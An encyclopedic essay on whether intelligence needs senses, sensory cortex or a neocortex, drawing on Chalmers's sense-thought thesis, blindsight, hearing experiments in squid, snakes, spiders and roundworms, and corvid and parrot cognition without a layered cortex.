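# Whether intelligence requires senses, sensory cortices or other familiar brain structures

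## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mind can think without senses. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume traced all simple ideas to impressions, whereas Descartes held that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. Neuroscientists later asked the narrower question of whether intelligence depends on the particular brain regions that process sensation in humans. Computer programs that learn from text have since led people to ask both questions again, often together, although evidence on one need not settle the other.

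Rooks, birds of the crow family, drop stones into a container of water until a floating worm comes within reach. Octopuses carry halved coconut shells out onto the sand and shelter in them later. Both cases appear in *What is cognition?* by Bayne, Brainard and colleagues (2019), a set of short essays by eleven researchers. A third case is GPT-4, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), which came in a text-only version and a version that also took in images. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) notes that the two versions usually did about equally well on standardised tests such as law-school exams.

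None of the three has anything like a human sensory cortex, but they differ in what else they lack. The rook has eyes, but its brain lacks the layered cortex of mammals. The octopus also has eyes, and more of its neurons are in its arms than in its central brain. The text-only model has no eyes, body or brain.

### From the eye to the visual cortex

The everyday word "sight" covers several stages. Light falls on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where rods and cones turn it into electrical signals. Bipolar cells carry these signals to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. The retina grows out of the embryonic forebrain, as *Educating the blind brain* points out, so central nervous tissue already processes the signal inside the eye.

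Most of the fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, which sends the signal on to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. According to *Neuroanatomy, Visual Pathway* (2022), from the medical reference StatPearls, a minority branch off to the midbrain, and some of these control the pupil. When a pupil narrows in bright light, the nervous system processes and responds to a visual signal without needing the cortex.

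The neocortex is the six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. "Sensory cortex" means the areas of the neocortex that first process signals from a given sense, such as the visual or auditory cortex. According to *Neuroimaging in posterior cortical atrophy* (De Gobbi Porto, da Silva and colleagues, 2025), cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to the orientation of edges, to colour and to motion, and neighbouring visual areas build on their output. Visual signals then follow two broad routes. One runs up into the parietal lobe and is used to locate things, perceive movement and guide action. The other runs forward into the temporal lobe and is used to recognise shapes, faces and objects.

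Signals from different senses converge in association cortex, which includes parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes. One example is the superior temporal sulcus, a fold in the temporal lobe. People who watch lips form one syllable while they hear another often perceive a syllable that the speaker never uttered, an illusion called the McGurk effect. *Multisensory integration in the mammalian brain* (Choi, Demir and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which disrupting this fold with magnetic pulses weakened the illusion. This is better evidence that the region contributes to combining sight and sound than a brain scan alone would be.

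The boundaries are looser than they look in a diagram. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure below the cortex, also combines sight and sound, though in cats its combined responses disappear when experimenters switch off two cortical areas that send it input. The labels "visual" and "auditory" cortex describe only an area's main function. Choi and colleagues report that in gerbils, a flash of light changed the response to sound in more than a quarter of the cells recorded in the primary auditory cortex.

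Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) leaves people blind in part of the visual field although their eyes work. Some of them can still tell an O from an X in the blind region when an experimenter makes them guess, and *Unconscious knowledge* cites a patient who walked around obstacles without help. Researchers call this blindsight, and it depends on routes that bypass V1. *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes an experiment in which macaques with V1 damage could still locate high-contrast targets in the affected field. When the experimenters temporarily inactivated the lateral geniculate nucleus, the monkeys lost this ability, and activity in other visual areas of the cortex vanished too. Visual processing can therefore continue after the loss of V1. But these monkeys still had plenty of other visual cortex, so blindsight doesn't show that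 an animal can do without sensory cortex altogether.

### Three claims about what intelligence needs

Someone who holds that intelligence needs the senses may have any of three claims in mind.

The most modest claim, the input claim, is that an intelligent system must take in some information from outside. A counterexample would be a system that thinks or solves problems without any input. Rooks, octopuses and language models don't qualify, because they all receive input, and text counts as input just as light does. A critic would also have to decide whether information that evolution or an engineer built into the system beforehand counts as coming from outside.

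According to the sensory claim, an intelligent system must not only take in information but also have sense-like experience, or at least represent things in a sense-like format. An intelligent system that took in information but had neither would be a counterexample. The text-only language model is the obvious candidate, but it is a counterexample only if its performance amounts to intelligence and it has neither sense-like experience nor sense-like representations. A defender of the claim can dispute either condition.

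The cortex claim is that intelligence requires a neocortex with sensory areas. One intelligent animal without a neocortex would refute it. Rooks and octopuses have no neocortex, so the only remaining question is whether their behaviour is intelligent.

Refuting one of these three claims does not necessarily refute the others. An intelligent rook would refute the cortex claim but not the sensory claim, because rooks can see. A brain with an intact neocortex and a lively imagination, cut off from every nerve since it first formed, would count against only the input claim. Chalmers's "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery, would refute all three.

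All three are claims about necessity, which is much stronger than usefulness. Picturing a problem can help a person solve it, and Chalmers accepts that in humans, sensory capacities seem to improve performance even on tasks that don't essentially involve the senses. This could be true even if all three claims are false.

### What counts as sensing

The meaning of the sensory claim depends on the meaning of "sense". Chalmers separates three things the word covers. Senses supply input from the outside world, involve a rich kind of felt experience, and involve analog or iconic representation. Such a representation varies with the thing it stands for, as a column of mercury rises with the temperature or the parts of a picture match the parts of a scene. Ordinary seeing has all three features, which is why people rarely notice that they are distinct.

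Nanay (2019) defines mental imagery as perceptual processing without corresponding stimulation of the relevant sense. For example, someone who pictures a red door in a dark room uses visual processing even though no red light has reached the eye.

Unconscious perception is perception without experience. Blindsight is a famous but contested example. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews the view that patients have a faint conscious impression but are reluctant to call it seeing. One patient was accurate only on trials where she reported some awareness on a graded scale. Another patient, GY, is evidence against this view. He could respond correctly to stimuli he did not report seeing, but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite of the right answer, such as "right" for an arrow that pointed left. If he could consciously hold the information in mind,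 he should have managed both tasks. But a patient with a very dim impression might also fail the harder task, so the dispute is still open. The case for unconscious perception doesn't depend on blindsight alone, since the paper also describes pathways in healthy people that help steer eye movements without awareness.

A digital sensor lacks an analog format. A camera that saves a scene as a string of numbers takes in information about the world, but the string is not a picture in the way a photographic print is.

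Chalmers counts something as sensing if any one of the strands is present. He chooses this broad definition because he wants to refute what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, and the more things count as sensing, the harder the thesis is to refute. Under this definition, text input counts as a sense, so a text-only language model is no longer an example of a system without senses. Someone who requires felt experience or an analog format can say that such a model has no senses, but should then be careful about saying that models that process images have them, because image files are normally digital too.

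Proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are) and interoception (the sense of the body's internal state) count as senses because they give information about the body, just as sight gives information about its surroundings. Chalmers initially excludes introspection, a mind's awareness of its own thoughts, from the senses.

### Cognition, thought and intelligence

Biologists use "cognition" more broadly than philosophers use "thought", and this difference alone causes much of the disagreement about animals. In Bayne and colleagues, the psychologist Richard Byrne applies the word to all acquiring, storing, retrieving and processing of information, conscious or not. The biologist Barbara Webb wants to reserve it for animals that can use a model of the world, for example to plan actions towards a goal they cannot currently perceive. Her definition excludes a cricket that follows a sound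 to its mate. The philosopher Tim Bayne ties cognition to concepts and sets two conditions for having a concept. An animal with concepts of itself, lions and eating must be able to recombine them, so that it can represent eating the lion as well as the lion eating it, and it must be able to represent lions when none are present.

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist in the same collection, divides the parties into liberals, who call any adaptive information processing cognitive if it can usefully be modeled as computation, and conservatives, who think cognition involves reasoning. The rooks, her example, are undoubtedly cognitive in the liberal sense, but she thinks they are no more likely to be reasoning than rats that press a lever for food, because reward could have taught both. Nicky Clayton, who studies cognition in birds, can agree with Heyes on everything the birds did and still differ over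 what to call it. She thinks a mixture of associative learning and further cognitive processes fits the experiments best.

In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that cognitive science cannot currently give conditions that pick out all and only the cases of cognition. We can still compare species using "cognition" in the wide sense, meaning the acquisition, storage and use of information to guide behaviour or thought, as long as we don't treat it as proof of reasoning. "Thought" is narrower. For Chalmers, it requires concepts and includes acts such as judging and wondering, and states such as believing and desiring. His standard example is judging that something is so.

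Intelligence is a matter of what a system can achieve. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) draws on the common features of dozens of definitions to define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to consensus, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) builds a formal measure from it. The definition doesn't mention brains, so it applies equally well to animals and machines.

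Definitions can decide the question before anyone studies an animal. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property that an agent has as it interacts with an environment. A being that proved theorems with no input or output would be thinking, on Chalmers's view, but it is hard to see how it could count as intelligent on Legg and Hutter's. On these definitions, intelligence may therefore require input even if thought does not. Ulric Neisser's classic textbook definition of cognition has a similar effect, because it covers the processes that transform, store and use *sensory* input. Anyone who adopts it makes sensing part of cognition by stipulation and learns nothing about whether a mind could exist without senses.

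Consciousness, or felt experience, is also distinct from the ability to reach goals in many settings. Neither Byrne's definition of intelligence nor Legg and Hutter's requires any feeling. Good evidence that an octopus solves problems would not show that it feels anything, and an argument that a language model feels nothing would not by itself show that it is unintelligent. Felt experience bears on the question only through the version of the sensory claim that makes sense-like experience a requirement for intelligence, and anyone who holds that version needs to argue for the link.

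### Necessary for whom

A claim that something is necessary for intelligence also has to specify whether it applies to humans, all animals, or any possible mind. Chalmers distinguishes the human version of the sense-thought thesis from an unrestricted one. Research on birds and octopuses makes it useful to consider a version that covers all animals as well.

A counterexample to a claim about a narrow group also refutes the same claim about any wider group that includes it, but evidence for the narrow claim may not support the wider one. If an octopus is intelligent, then the cortex claim is false of animals and of possible minds in general, but it may still be true of people. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense, including the bodily ones, from birth, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop the ability to think. Even if he is right, that could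 be a fact about how human brains grow, and it might not apply to a machine. On Chalmers's reading, Aristotle and Aquinas made a similar distinction, holding that human thought depends on the senses and that angels think without any.

The word "needs" is also ambiguous. Sensing might be a cause of thought, which a developing mind requires to get started, or an ingredient, which is part of thinking at every moment. The sense-thought thesis allows for both, because it requires only that a thinker could sense at some time. If a person loses a sense at forty and goes on thinking about what it used to supply, that is evidence about whether sensing is an ingredient of thought, but hardly any evidence about whether it is a cause.

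## When an animal counts as lacking a sense or a brain structure

To use an animal as a counterexample to the sensory claim or the cortex claim, one must show that it really lacks the sense or the structure, which can be hard. Biologists once thought squid, snakes, salamanders and roundworms were deaf, but later experiments found that all of them respond to sound.

### Four kinds of lack

An animal may lack a sense organ, such as an ear. It may lack the sense itself, as when it can't detect sound by any route. It may lack a brain region devoted to the sense, such as an auditory cortex. Or its brain may contain nothing that does what such a region does in mammals.

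An animal that lacks a sense organ, a sense or a brain structure does not necessarily lack the others. The roundworm *C. elegans* has no ears but backs away from sound. A deaf person usually has both ears and an auditory cortex. People with blindsight have lost the primary visual cortex but keep some ability to respond to light. A rook hears without a mammalian auditory cortex, so something else in its brain must process sound.

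Which lack matters depends on the claim. If an intelligent animal has no neocortex, a defender of the cortex claim could still argue that intelligence needs something that performs the cortex's functions. Only an intelligent animal with nothing that performs them would refute this weaker claim. To refute the sensory claim, an intelligent animal would have to lack every sensory capacity, not just particular organs or brain regions. Even a completely deaf squid could still see, so none of the supposedly deaf animals could have refuted the sensory claim. They are useful because they show how often confident reports that an animal lacked a sense turned out to be false.

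### Testing for an absence

The quickest test is to dissect the animal and look for the organ, but a missing part doesn't always mean a missing sense. *The Doctor and the Snake*, a 1985 article, states that adders have "no organ of hearing as the tympanum is absent". The lack of a tympanum, or eardrum, rules out only the kind of hearing that depends on one, and snakes still have an inner ear.

Behaviour is better evidence, as long as the experimenter can exclude other cues. A loudspeaker can shake the floor or move water, and an animal that flinches may have felt the movement rather than heard the sound. Animals may also ignore sounds they can hear. Experimenters can get round this with conditioning, in which they repeatedly pair a sound with something that matters to the animal until the animal reacts to the sound alone.

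Experimenters can also record directly from nerve cells. If the cells respond, the signal is reaching the nervous system, though the animal may not use it. To find out how the signal gets there, experimenters remove or disable the suspected organ, cells or genes and check whether the response disappears. They need a control, because the injury alone might stop the animal from responding.

All these tests can give false negatives. The sound may have the wrong frequency, be too faint, or come from the wrong kind of source, or the animal may respond in a way that nobody is recording. *Dynamic vibration-driven feedback shapes predator–prey interactions in an orb-weaving spider* cites classical experiments in which airborne cues did not make two kinds of orb-weaving spider attack, but web vibrations did. This is good evidence about how these spiders hunt, but only weak evidence that they can't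 detect airborne sound. Ogre-faced spiders do detect it.

### Pressure and particle motion

Several disputes about deaf animals depend on the distinction between the two components of a sound wave. The pressure of the air or water rises and falls, and its particles move back and forth. An animal can detect either component, but each requires different anatomy.

To detect pressure, an animal generally needs something that pressure can squeeze or push in, such as an eardrum with air behind it or, in many fish, a gas-filled swim bladder. An animal without a gas-filled structure has roughly the same density as water, so its whole body moves with the sound. *The sense of hearing in the Pacific oyster, Magallana gigas* explains that such an animal can still detect the motion if it has a dense mass resting on sensory hair cells. The mass lags behind the body and bends the hairs.

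These movements are tiny. *A general mechanism of airborne hearing in recent and early non-tympanate tetrapods* (Christensen-Dalsgaard, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the velocity of water particles in a sound wave as *p*/*ρc*, where *p* is the sound pressure, *ρ* the density of the water and *c* the speed of sound in it. At a pressure of one pascal, the velocity is 0.6 micrometres per second, and at frequencies above about 105 hertz (cycles per second) the particles move less than a nanometre, which is close to the limit of what hair cells can detect.

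On land, most of the sound bounces off the animal because its body is much denser than air, but the rest still pushes the body slightly. For an animal that is small compared with the wavelength, the model that Christensen-Dalsgaard and colleagues use gives a velocity of about 2*p*/*ρc*, where *ρ* is now the density of the animal and *c* the speed of sound in air. One pascal then moves the head at about 5.5 micrometres per second. The same pressure moves a sensitive mammalian eardrum at about 1,000 micrometres per second, roughly 200 times as fast. So an animal that has lost its eardrums but kept its inner ears should still hear on land, though poorly, especially at high frequencies.

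Salamanders fit this prediction fairly well. They have no eardrums, and Capshaw, Soares and colleagues note in *Acoustic reception in salamanders* that they had "long been considered functionally deaf" on land. Christensen-Dalsgaard and colleagues review recordings from eight species, which responded to airborne sound at levels between 57 and 85 decibels and were most sensitive at 100 to 250 hertz. Ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels. Experimenters found that these sounds shook the salamanders' heads about as strongly as the weakest vibration the animals could detect directly. The model had predicted sound-induced movement about 10 decibels below the threshold measured with lasers, so it captures the mechanism better than the exact figures.

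### Squid, octopuses and cuttlefish

Toothed whales produce intense clicks, and biologists once suspected that the clicks could stun prey. As Mooney (2012) recounts, Moynihan suggested in 1985 that squid might be deaf to avoid being stunned. Hanlon and Budelmann replied in 1987, using anatomy and observations of behaviour, that cephalopods, the group that includes squid, octopuses and cuttlefish, are probably not deaf. Samson and Mooney (2016) trace the first report of such evidence to 1910, when Baglioni noted that octopuses reacted to low-frequency vibrations and water movements.

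The anatomical argument was that the statocyst, a balance organ in which a dense mass sits on hair cells, should respond to particle motion. Packard and colleagues tested this in 1990 by conditioning one species each of squid, octopus and cuttlefish, and all three detected motion at frequencies from 1 to 100 hertz.

Later experimenters placed electrodes beside the statocysts of anaesthetised longfin squid and played tones through an underwater speaker. To separate motion from pressure, they also laid squid in a bowl on a shaking platform, which moved the animals with hardly any change in pressure. The squid responded to frequencies between 30 and 500 hertz, and were most sensitive between 100 and 200. At the frequencies they detected best, the minimum acceleration needed to produce a response was similar for the speaker and the platform, so the squid were detecting motion, not pressure. The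 responses disappeared in three squid after surgery destroyed their statocysts, but persisted in three others that had the same surgery with their statocysts left intact.

The experiment also showed how a false negative can occur. In two squid, the response disappeared when the water cooled to about 7°C and returned when it warmed up, so someone who tested them only in cold water might have concluded that they were deaf.

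Positive results can also mislead. An earlier team reported that squid and octopuses responded to sound up to 1,600 hertz, but it measured only the pressure and held its squid at the water surface. Water there can move a great deal even when the pressure is low, so the squid may have been responding to strong motion.

Moynihan may still have been right that squid don't hear the clicks. In another experiment, simulated whale clicks neither disabled squid nor made them try to escape. But if the clicks don't stun squid, squid don't need to be deaf to defend themselves, and being insensitive to ultrasound is not the same as being deaf. According to *A critical period of susceptibility to sound in the sensory cells*, cephalopods also have lines of hair cells on the head and arms that detect local water movements. Even a squid without statocysts might therefore detect some nearby disturbances.

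### Snakes

In snakes, the small bone that leads to the inner ear connects to the jaw instead of an eardrum. According to *Hearing with an atympanic ear* (2012), this anatomy should make snakes very sensitive to ground vibrations and very poor at detecting sound pressure in air. Experiments on royal pythons largely confirmed this. In *Snakes hear by detection of sound-induced skull vibrations*, Bech Christensen, Christensen-Dalsgaard and colleagues (2012) concluded that pythons have lost effective pressure hearing but detect airborne sound when it makes their heads vibrate.

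Zdenek, Staples and colleagues (2023), in *Sound garden*, tested whether freely moving snakes change their behaviour in response to airborne sound. They put 19 captive-bred Australian snakes from five genera in a soundproof room, one at a time, and ran 304 trials. In each trial the snake was exposed to 30 seconds of either silence or 85-decibel noise in one of three frequency bands (0–150, 150–300 or 300–450 hertz). A sensor on the floor showed that only the lowest band shook the ground, so ground vibration could not explain a response to the other two.

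Taipans became more likely to show defensive or cautious behaviour, such as freezing or hissing, in all three bands. Only woma pythons moved significantly more in response to sound, while taipans, brown snakes and death adders were more likely to move away from the speaker. The experimenters knew when the sound was on, which could have influenced what they recorded, although most of the behaviours were easy to identify. Death adders, which ambush their prey, never behaved defensively in the silent trials and did so too rarely overall for the statistical model. Because genera respond differently, an experimenter who tested only death adders and looked only for defensive behaviour could easily have missed that snakes hear.

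Bruce Young, who had earlier found that rattlesnakes respond to airborne sound, wonders in Discover magazine whether detecting sound through vibrations of the body should count as hearing. He also wants to know which pathway in the brain carries the signal. Finding it would show whether a snake processes sound separately from touch. But vibration can't by itself rule out hearing, since an eardrum vibrates too. Snakes hear if "hearing" means detecting sound by any route, but if it means detection by a specialised system, the answer depends partly on the brain pathway.

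### Jumping spiders and roundworms

Snakes have inner ears, but spiders have neither inner ears nor eardrums. Biologists generally assumed that the fine hairs on spiders' bodies could detect sound only close to its source, within about one wavelength. Shamble, Menda and colleagues (2016), in *Airborne Acoustic Perception by a Jumping Spider*, tested this on *Phidippus audax*, a species better known for its eyesight. They played tones at 65 decibels from a speaker two metres away. The spiders stood on a 14-kilogram metal block, which kept floor vibrations below the level spiders can feel.

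The 23 jumping spiders that heard an 80-hertz tone responded far more than the 10 that heard no tone, most often by freezing about a tenth of a second after the tone began. The 22 spiders that were played a 2,000-hertz tone responded no more than the spiders in silence. If Shamble and colleagues had tested only the higher tone, their experiment would have looked like good evidence that jumping spiders are deaf.

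The experimenters also recorded from the spiders' brains. Some nerve cells responded to sound from more than three metres away, including in a chamber built to prevent echoes. The old rule of thumb would exclude tones above about 115 hertz at that distance, but the cells responded to tones of up to 350 hertz. Particle motion weakens with distance but does not stop at one wavelength, so a sensitive enough hair can detect it further away. Cells that responded to sound also responded when the experimenters moved a single foreleg hair with a tiny mechanical shaker. The hairs therefore probably detect the sound, though they may not be the only detectors.

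*C. elegans* responds to airborne sound even though it has nothing resembling an ear. In *The nematode C. elegans senses airborne sound*, Iliff, Wang and colleagues (2021) aimed a small speaker at one end of the worm. Sound at the head made it reverse, and sound at the tail made it speed forward. The worms responded to frequencies from 100 hertz, the lowest the speaker could produce, up to 5,000 hertz.

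Iliff and colleagues checked whether the worms were instead feeling the jelly beneath them shake. They tested mutant worms whose touch cells had degenerated. These worms no longer reacted to vibrations of the jelly, but they avoided sound normally. Laser measurements showed that the sound barely moved the jelly but clearly vibrated the worms' skin. In mutants with damaged skin, the skin vibrated much less and the worms mostly stopped avoiding sound, although they still avoided a harmful salt solution or similar osmotic shock.

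The experimenters then traced the signal to two types of nerve cell attached to the skin, FLP and PVD. Destroying or temporarily silencing FLP cells impaired the reversals, and doing the same to PVD cells impaired the forward escape. Both types became active during sound even in worms with mutations that block the release of chemical signals between nerve cells, which suggests that they detect the sound themselves rather than only respond to signals from other cells.

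Earlier researchers may have missed the worms' response to sound partly because their speakers were too large. *Characterization of auditory sensation in C. elegans* (Wang, Ronan and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, explains that the worms respond to differences in pressure along the body, not to the overall sound level. The worm is about a millimetre long, and only a small source produces a steep enough pressure difference over that distance. The paper recommends a speaker opening of less than three millimetres. Worms could therefore fail to react to a large loudspeaker even when the sound was loud.

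Christensen-Dalsgaard and colleagues mention that some frogs without eardrums may have become insensitive to the calls of their own species, and may instead watch for the movements of a calling male. Even this evidence concerns particular sounds, so a report that an animal "cannot hear" should include the frequencies, sound levels and sources tested.

### A backbone is not a spinal cord

The word "spine" causes a similar confusion because it can refer to either the backbone or the spinal cord. The backbone is a column of bones or cartilage that supports the body. The spinal cord is nervous tissue that runs through the backbone and carries signals between the brain and much of the body. A person can break a bone in the back without losing any feeling if the cord is undamaged.

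Invertebrates are animals without a backbone, whatever kind of nervous system they have. Amphioxus, a small fish-like sea animal, has a nerve cord along its back but no backbone. Insects and ragworms have a brain joined to a nerve cord along the belly. The squid, spiders and worms in the hearing experiments are also invertebrates, and all of them sense the world and process what they sense.

Even in animals that have a spinal cord, some senses do not depend on it. The optic nerve and the nerve from the inner ear reach the brain without passing through it. So the lack of a spine is never by itself a reason to think that an animal lacks senses, a brain or intelligence.

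### Homology and convergence

Whether two animals have "the same" structure can depend on what "same" means. Two structures are homologous if both derive from one structure in a common ancestor, and convergent if they resemble each other but evolved separately. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, because the common ancestor of bats and birds had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

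A frog's ear and a human ear are also partly homologous and partly convergent. Land vertebrates inherited the inner ear from their fish ancestors, but the major groups evolved eardrums independently, more than 120 million years after the first four-limbed animals appeared, according to Christensen-Dalsgaard and colleagues. Another standard example of convergence is the lines of hair cells on cephalopods and the similar lines along the sides of fish.

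Whether two brain structures are homologous and whether they do the same job are separate questions. An animal can therefore lack the homologue of a mammalian brain region and still have another structure that does the same job. In birds, these questions arise about the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. They also arise for insects and worms, which are much more distantly related to mammals.

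### Do worms have a relative of the cortex?

Mushroom bodies are paired structures, dense with small nerve cells, in the brains of insects and some marine worms. Insects use them to form associative memories, such as a link between a smell and food. In 2010 Tomer and colleagues proposed that the mushroom bodies of the ragworm *Platynereis dumerilii* and the vertebrate pallium evolved from the same structure, a centre for sensing and association in their last common ancestor.

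Their argument rests on which genes are active in which parts of the developing brain. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* gives some examples. The gene *FoxG1* is active in the pallium and at the tip of the worm's brain. The signalling gene *Wnt5/8* is active in the pallium and in the mushroom bodies, and in both animals its active regions lie on either side of a zone where another gene, *Hh*, is active. This shared arrangement is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than a single shared gene would be.

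*Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* reports that cells in the worm's mushroom bodies responded to chemicals in the water later than cells in its main sense organs did. This delay is consistent with the mushroom bodies combining signals that other cells have already detected. But it would be equally consistent with that if the structures had evolved independently, so it supports the claim of similar functions more than the claim of common descent.

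The main objection is that if the common ancestor had such a structure, many of its descendants between these distant groups should have one too, unless they lost it. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* points out that two major groups of segmented worms lack comparable structures, which suggests that mushroom bodies arose later, within the segmented worms. It calls homology claims based on two distant groups "highly tentative" at best. *Lophotrochozoan neuroanatomy* adds that cephalopods have no mushroom bodies and that a search in a ribbon worm found no clear ones, though it allows that some cell clusters could be homologous without having the typical shape.

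Repeated loss is possible, and *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida* proposes it for the segmented worms. But each further loss makes the proposal less plausible. Shared genes are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because evolution can reuse an old set of genes to build a new structure. *Five Breakthroughs* reports a general consensus that the pallium emerged with the vertebrates, since even lampreys have one and amphioxus appears not to. On the present evidence, the whole structure seems less likely to have been inherited from a common ancestor than some of the genes that lay it out.

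Whether an insect lacks a brain structure therefore depends on how the structure is described. Everyone in this dispute agrees that insects have no neocortex. They have a relative of the pallium if Tomer and colleagues are right. Either way, they have a structure that forms associative memories, which is part of what the pallium does in mammals. The cortex claim concerns the neocortex, so an intelligent insect would refute it even if the mushroom body and the pallium shared an ancestor. A defender who counted the mushroom body as a kind of cortex would be dropping the requirement for a neocortex and claiming only that intelligence needs some centre for association.

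## Complex cognition in birds, which have no layered cortex

Ruhr University Bochum's *What Makes Birds So Smart?* recounts that many researchers since the late nineteenth century have believed that high intelligence requires a large brain with a cerebral cortex. In 1903, the anatomist Ludwig Edinger and his colleagues gave this belief an evolutionary basis by describing the vertebrate brain as evolving through a series of additions, with the mammalian neocortex as the last and most advanced. They found no layered sheet in birds and took most of the bird forebrain for an overgrown striatum, a structure beneath the pallium. They concluded that birds act on instinct and are incapable of higher cognition.

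Kirsch, Güntürkün and Rose (2008), in *Insight without cortex*, use the name "cortex is special" for the argument that because mammals rely on the neocortex for their most advanced cognition, an animal without one must be limited. But even if every mammal plans with its neocortex, some other structure might also be able to support planning.

Edinger was also wrong about the anatomy. In 2002 neuroscientists met at Duke University to revise the names for parts of the bird brain. They concluded from genetic, chemical and anatomical evidence that most of the bird's cerebrum is pallium. The striatum takes up about the same share of the cerebrum as in mammals.

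### The argument from clever birds

Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016), in *Cognition without Cortex*, turn the old inference around. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Corvids (the crow family) and parrots match apes in complex cognition, across many kinds of task.
2. These birds have a large pallium but no neocortex.
3. Therefore complex cognition does not require a layered cortex.

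The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and a weaker behavioural premise would also be enough. A crow that planned less well than a chimpanzee would still be a counterexample, as long as it really planned. So how birds compare with apes matters less than whether the birds' successes might come from cues, simple habits or a narrow instinct.

### What the birds did

Kirsch and colleagues describe an experiment that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2007 on seven New Caledonian crows, a species that makes tools in the wild. Meat lay in a hole 15 centimetres deep. An 18-centimetre stick was long enough to reach it, but was too far inside a box for the crow's bill. A 5-centimetre stick lay in front of the box, too short to reach the meat but long enough to fetch the other stick. Six of the seven crows first tried to get the long stick with the short one, and four of them got the meat on the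 first trial.

Kirsch and colleagues take this as evidence that the crows reasoned by analogy. Success on the first trial shows that the crows didn't learn the sequence gradually during the experiment. But wild New Caledonian crows often fish for food with sticks, so a crow might, without drawing any analogy, apply that familiar action to a stick it can't reach. Either way, the crows solved a new problem, which is what matters for the claim about the cortex, though how they solved it is less certain.

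The best-known evidence that birds understand other minds is more contested. In 2001 Emery and Clayton let western scrub jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched, and later let them recover it in private. Jays that had previously stolen another bird's food moved their own to new places if another jay had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not. Kirsch and colleagues infer that the jays that had stolen projected their own experience onto the watcher.

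Critics reply that jays and ravens depend on stored food, so evolution may have given them skills that work only for hiding food, unlike the flexible skills of primates. Güntürkün and Bugnyar call this too restrictive, because corvids also form alliances, console one another after fights and do well in laboratory tasks unrelated to stored food. This is a good answer to the claim that corvids are clever in only one domain, but it doesn't settle what the jays understood. A history of theft could make a jay wary of onlookers without giving it any idea of what an onlooker knows.

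Experimenters can also influence an animal unintentionally. Alex, an African grey parrot, learned to name objects and to say whether two things were the same or different, but critics suspected that his testers had given him cues. Later researchers tested parrots and corvids on touchscreens, which removes that possibility. Goffin's cockatoos tested this way could choose the right picture by ruling out the wrong one, though they also used other strategies.

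Whether the birds match apes depends on the task. In one kind of test, an animal that holds on to a piece of food can later exchange it for something better. Crows and ravens waited at most three to six minutes for a food they preferred, and at most 20 seconds for a larger amount of the same food. Chimpanzees and macaques waited three to four minutes for a larger amount. The mirror test checks whether an animal notices a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. Two of five magpies passed, but New Caledonian crows, grey parrots and keas didn't use a mirror to inspect themselves.

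*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) cites a study in which ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates, except on spatial tasks. Pigeons learn more slowly than corvids and parrots and need more examples to pick up an abstract rule. The evidence that intelligence doesn't require a layered cortex therefore comes mainly from corvids and parrots.

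Cecilia Heyes doubted that the rooks were reasoning, because reward could have taught them the same behaviour, and her doubt also applies to some of these results. Güntürkün and Bugnyar accept that similar behaviour may come from different mental processes. But corvids count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition whether or not they reason as apes do.

### Clusters instead of layers

In most of the bird pallium, nerve cells sit in rounded clusters instead of stacked sheets. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor roughly 320 million years ago, and since then the upper part of the embryonic pallium has evolved into the neocortex in mammals and the hyperpallium in birds. Most of the other clusters belong to the dorsal ventricular ridge, which has no agreed counterpart in mammals.

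Signals from the senses reach the bird pallium through the thalamus, as they do in mammals. Within the ridge, one visual pathway ends in a cluster called the entopallium, and sound signals arrive in an area called Field L. The hyperpallium also receives sensory signals. Some cells receive a signal, others combine it with other signals, and a third group sends the result out of the pallium. The mammalian neocortex has the same three stages. A crow therefore has brain regions that function as a sensory cortex, although it has no neocortex.

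The nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL, is at the back of a bird's forebrain. Researchers compare it to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the mammalian frontal lobe, which supports planning and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Both areas combine signals from several senses and connect to areas that control movement. Both also have the pallium's densest supply of fibres that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries feedback about success. Some NCL cells stay active while a bird remembers something during a delay, and others respond to rules, categories or numbers, including zero.

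Cells might be active during a task without being needed for it, so experiments that damage a brain area provide stronger evidence of what it does. According to Güntürkün and Bugnyar, damage to the NCL impairs working memory and the other abilities that depend on the prefrontal cortex in mammals. The NCL and the prefrontal cortex lie at opposite ends of the forebrain and seem to develop from different parts of the pallium, which suggests that they are convergent rather than homologous.

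### How a small brain holds enough neurons

Corvid and parrot brains weigh between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues published neuron counts that help explain how such small brains can support complex cognition. Güntürkün and colleagues report that bird brains have about twice as many neurons in a given volume as primate brains, and up to four times as many as rodent brains. A larger share of these neurons is in the pallium, with 78 per cent in songbirds (which include the corvids) and 62 per cent in parrots, compared with 19 per cent in primates. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons.

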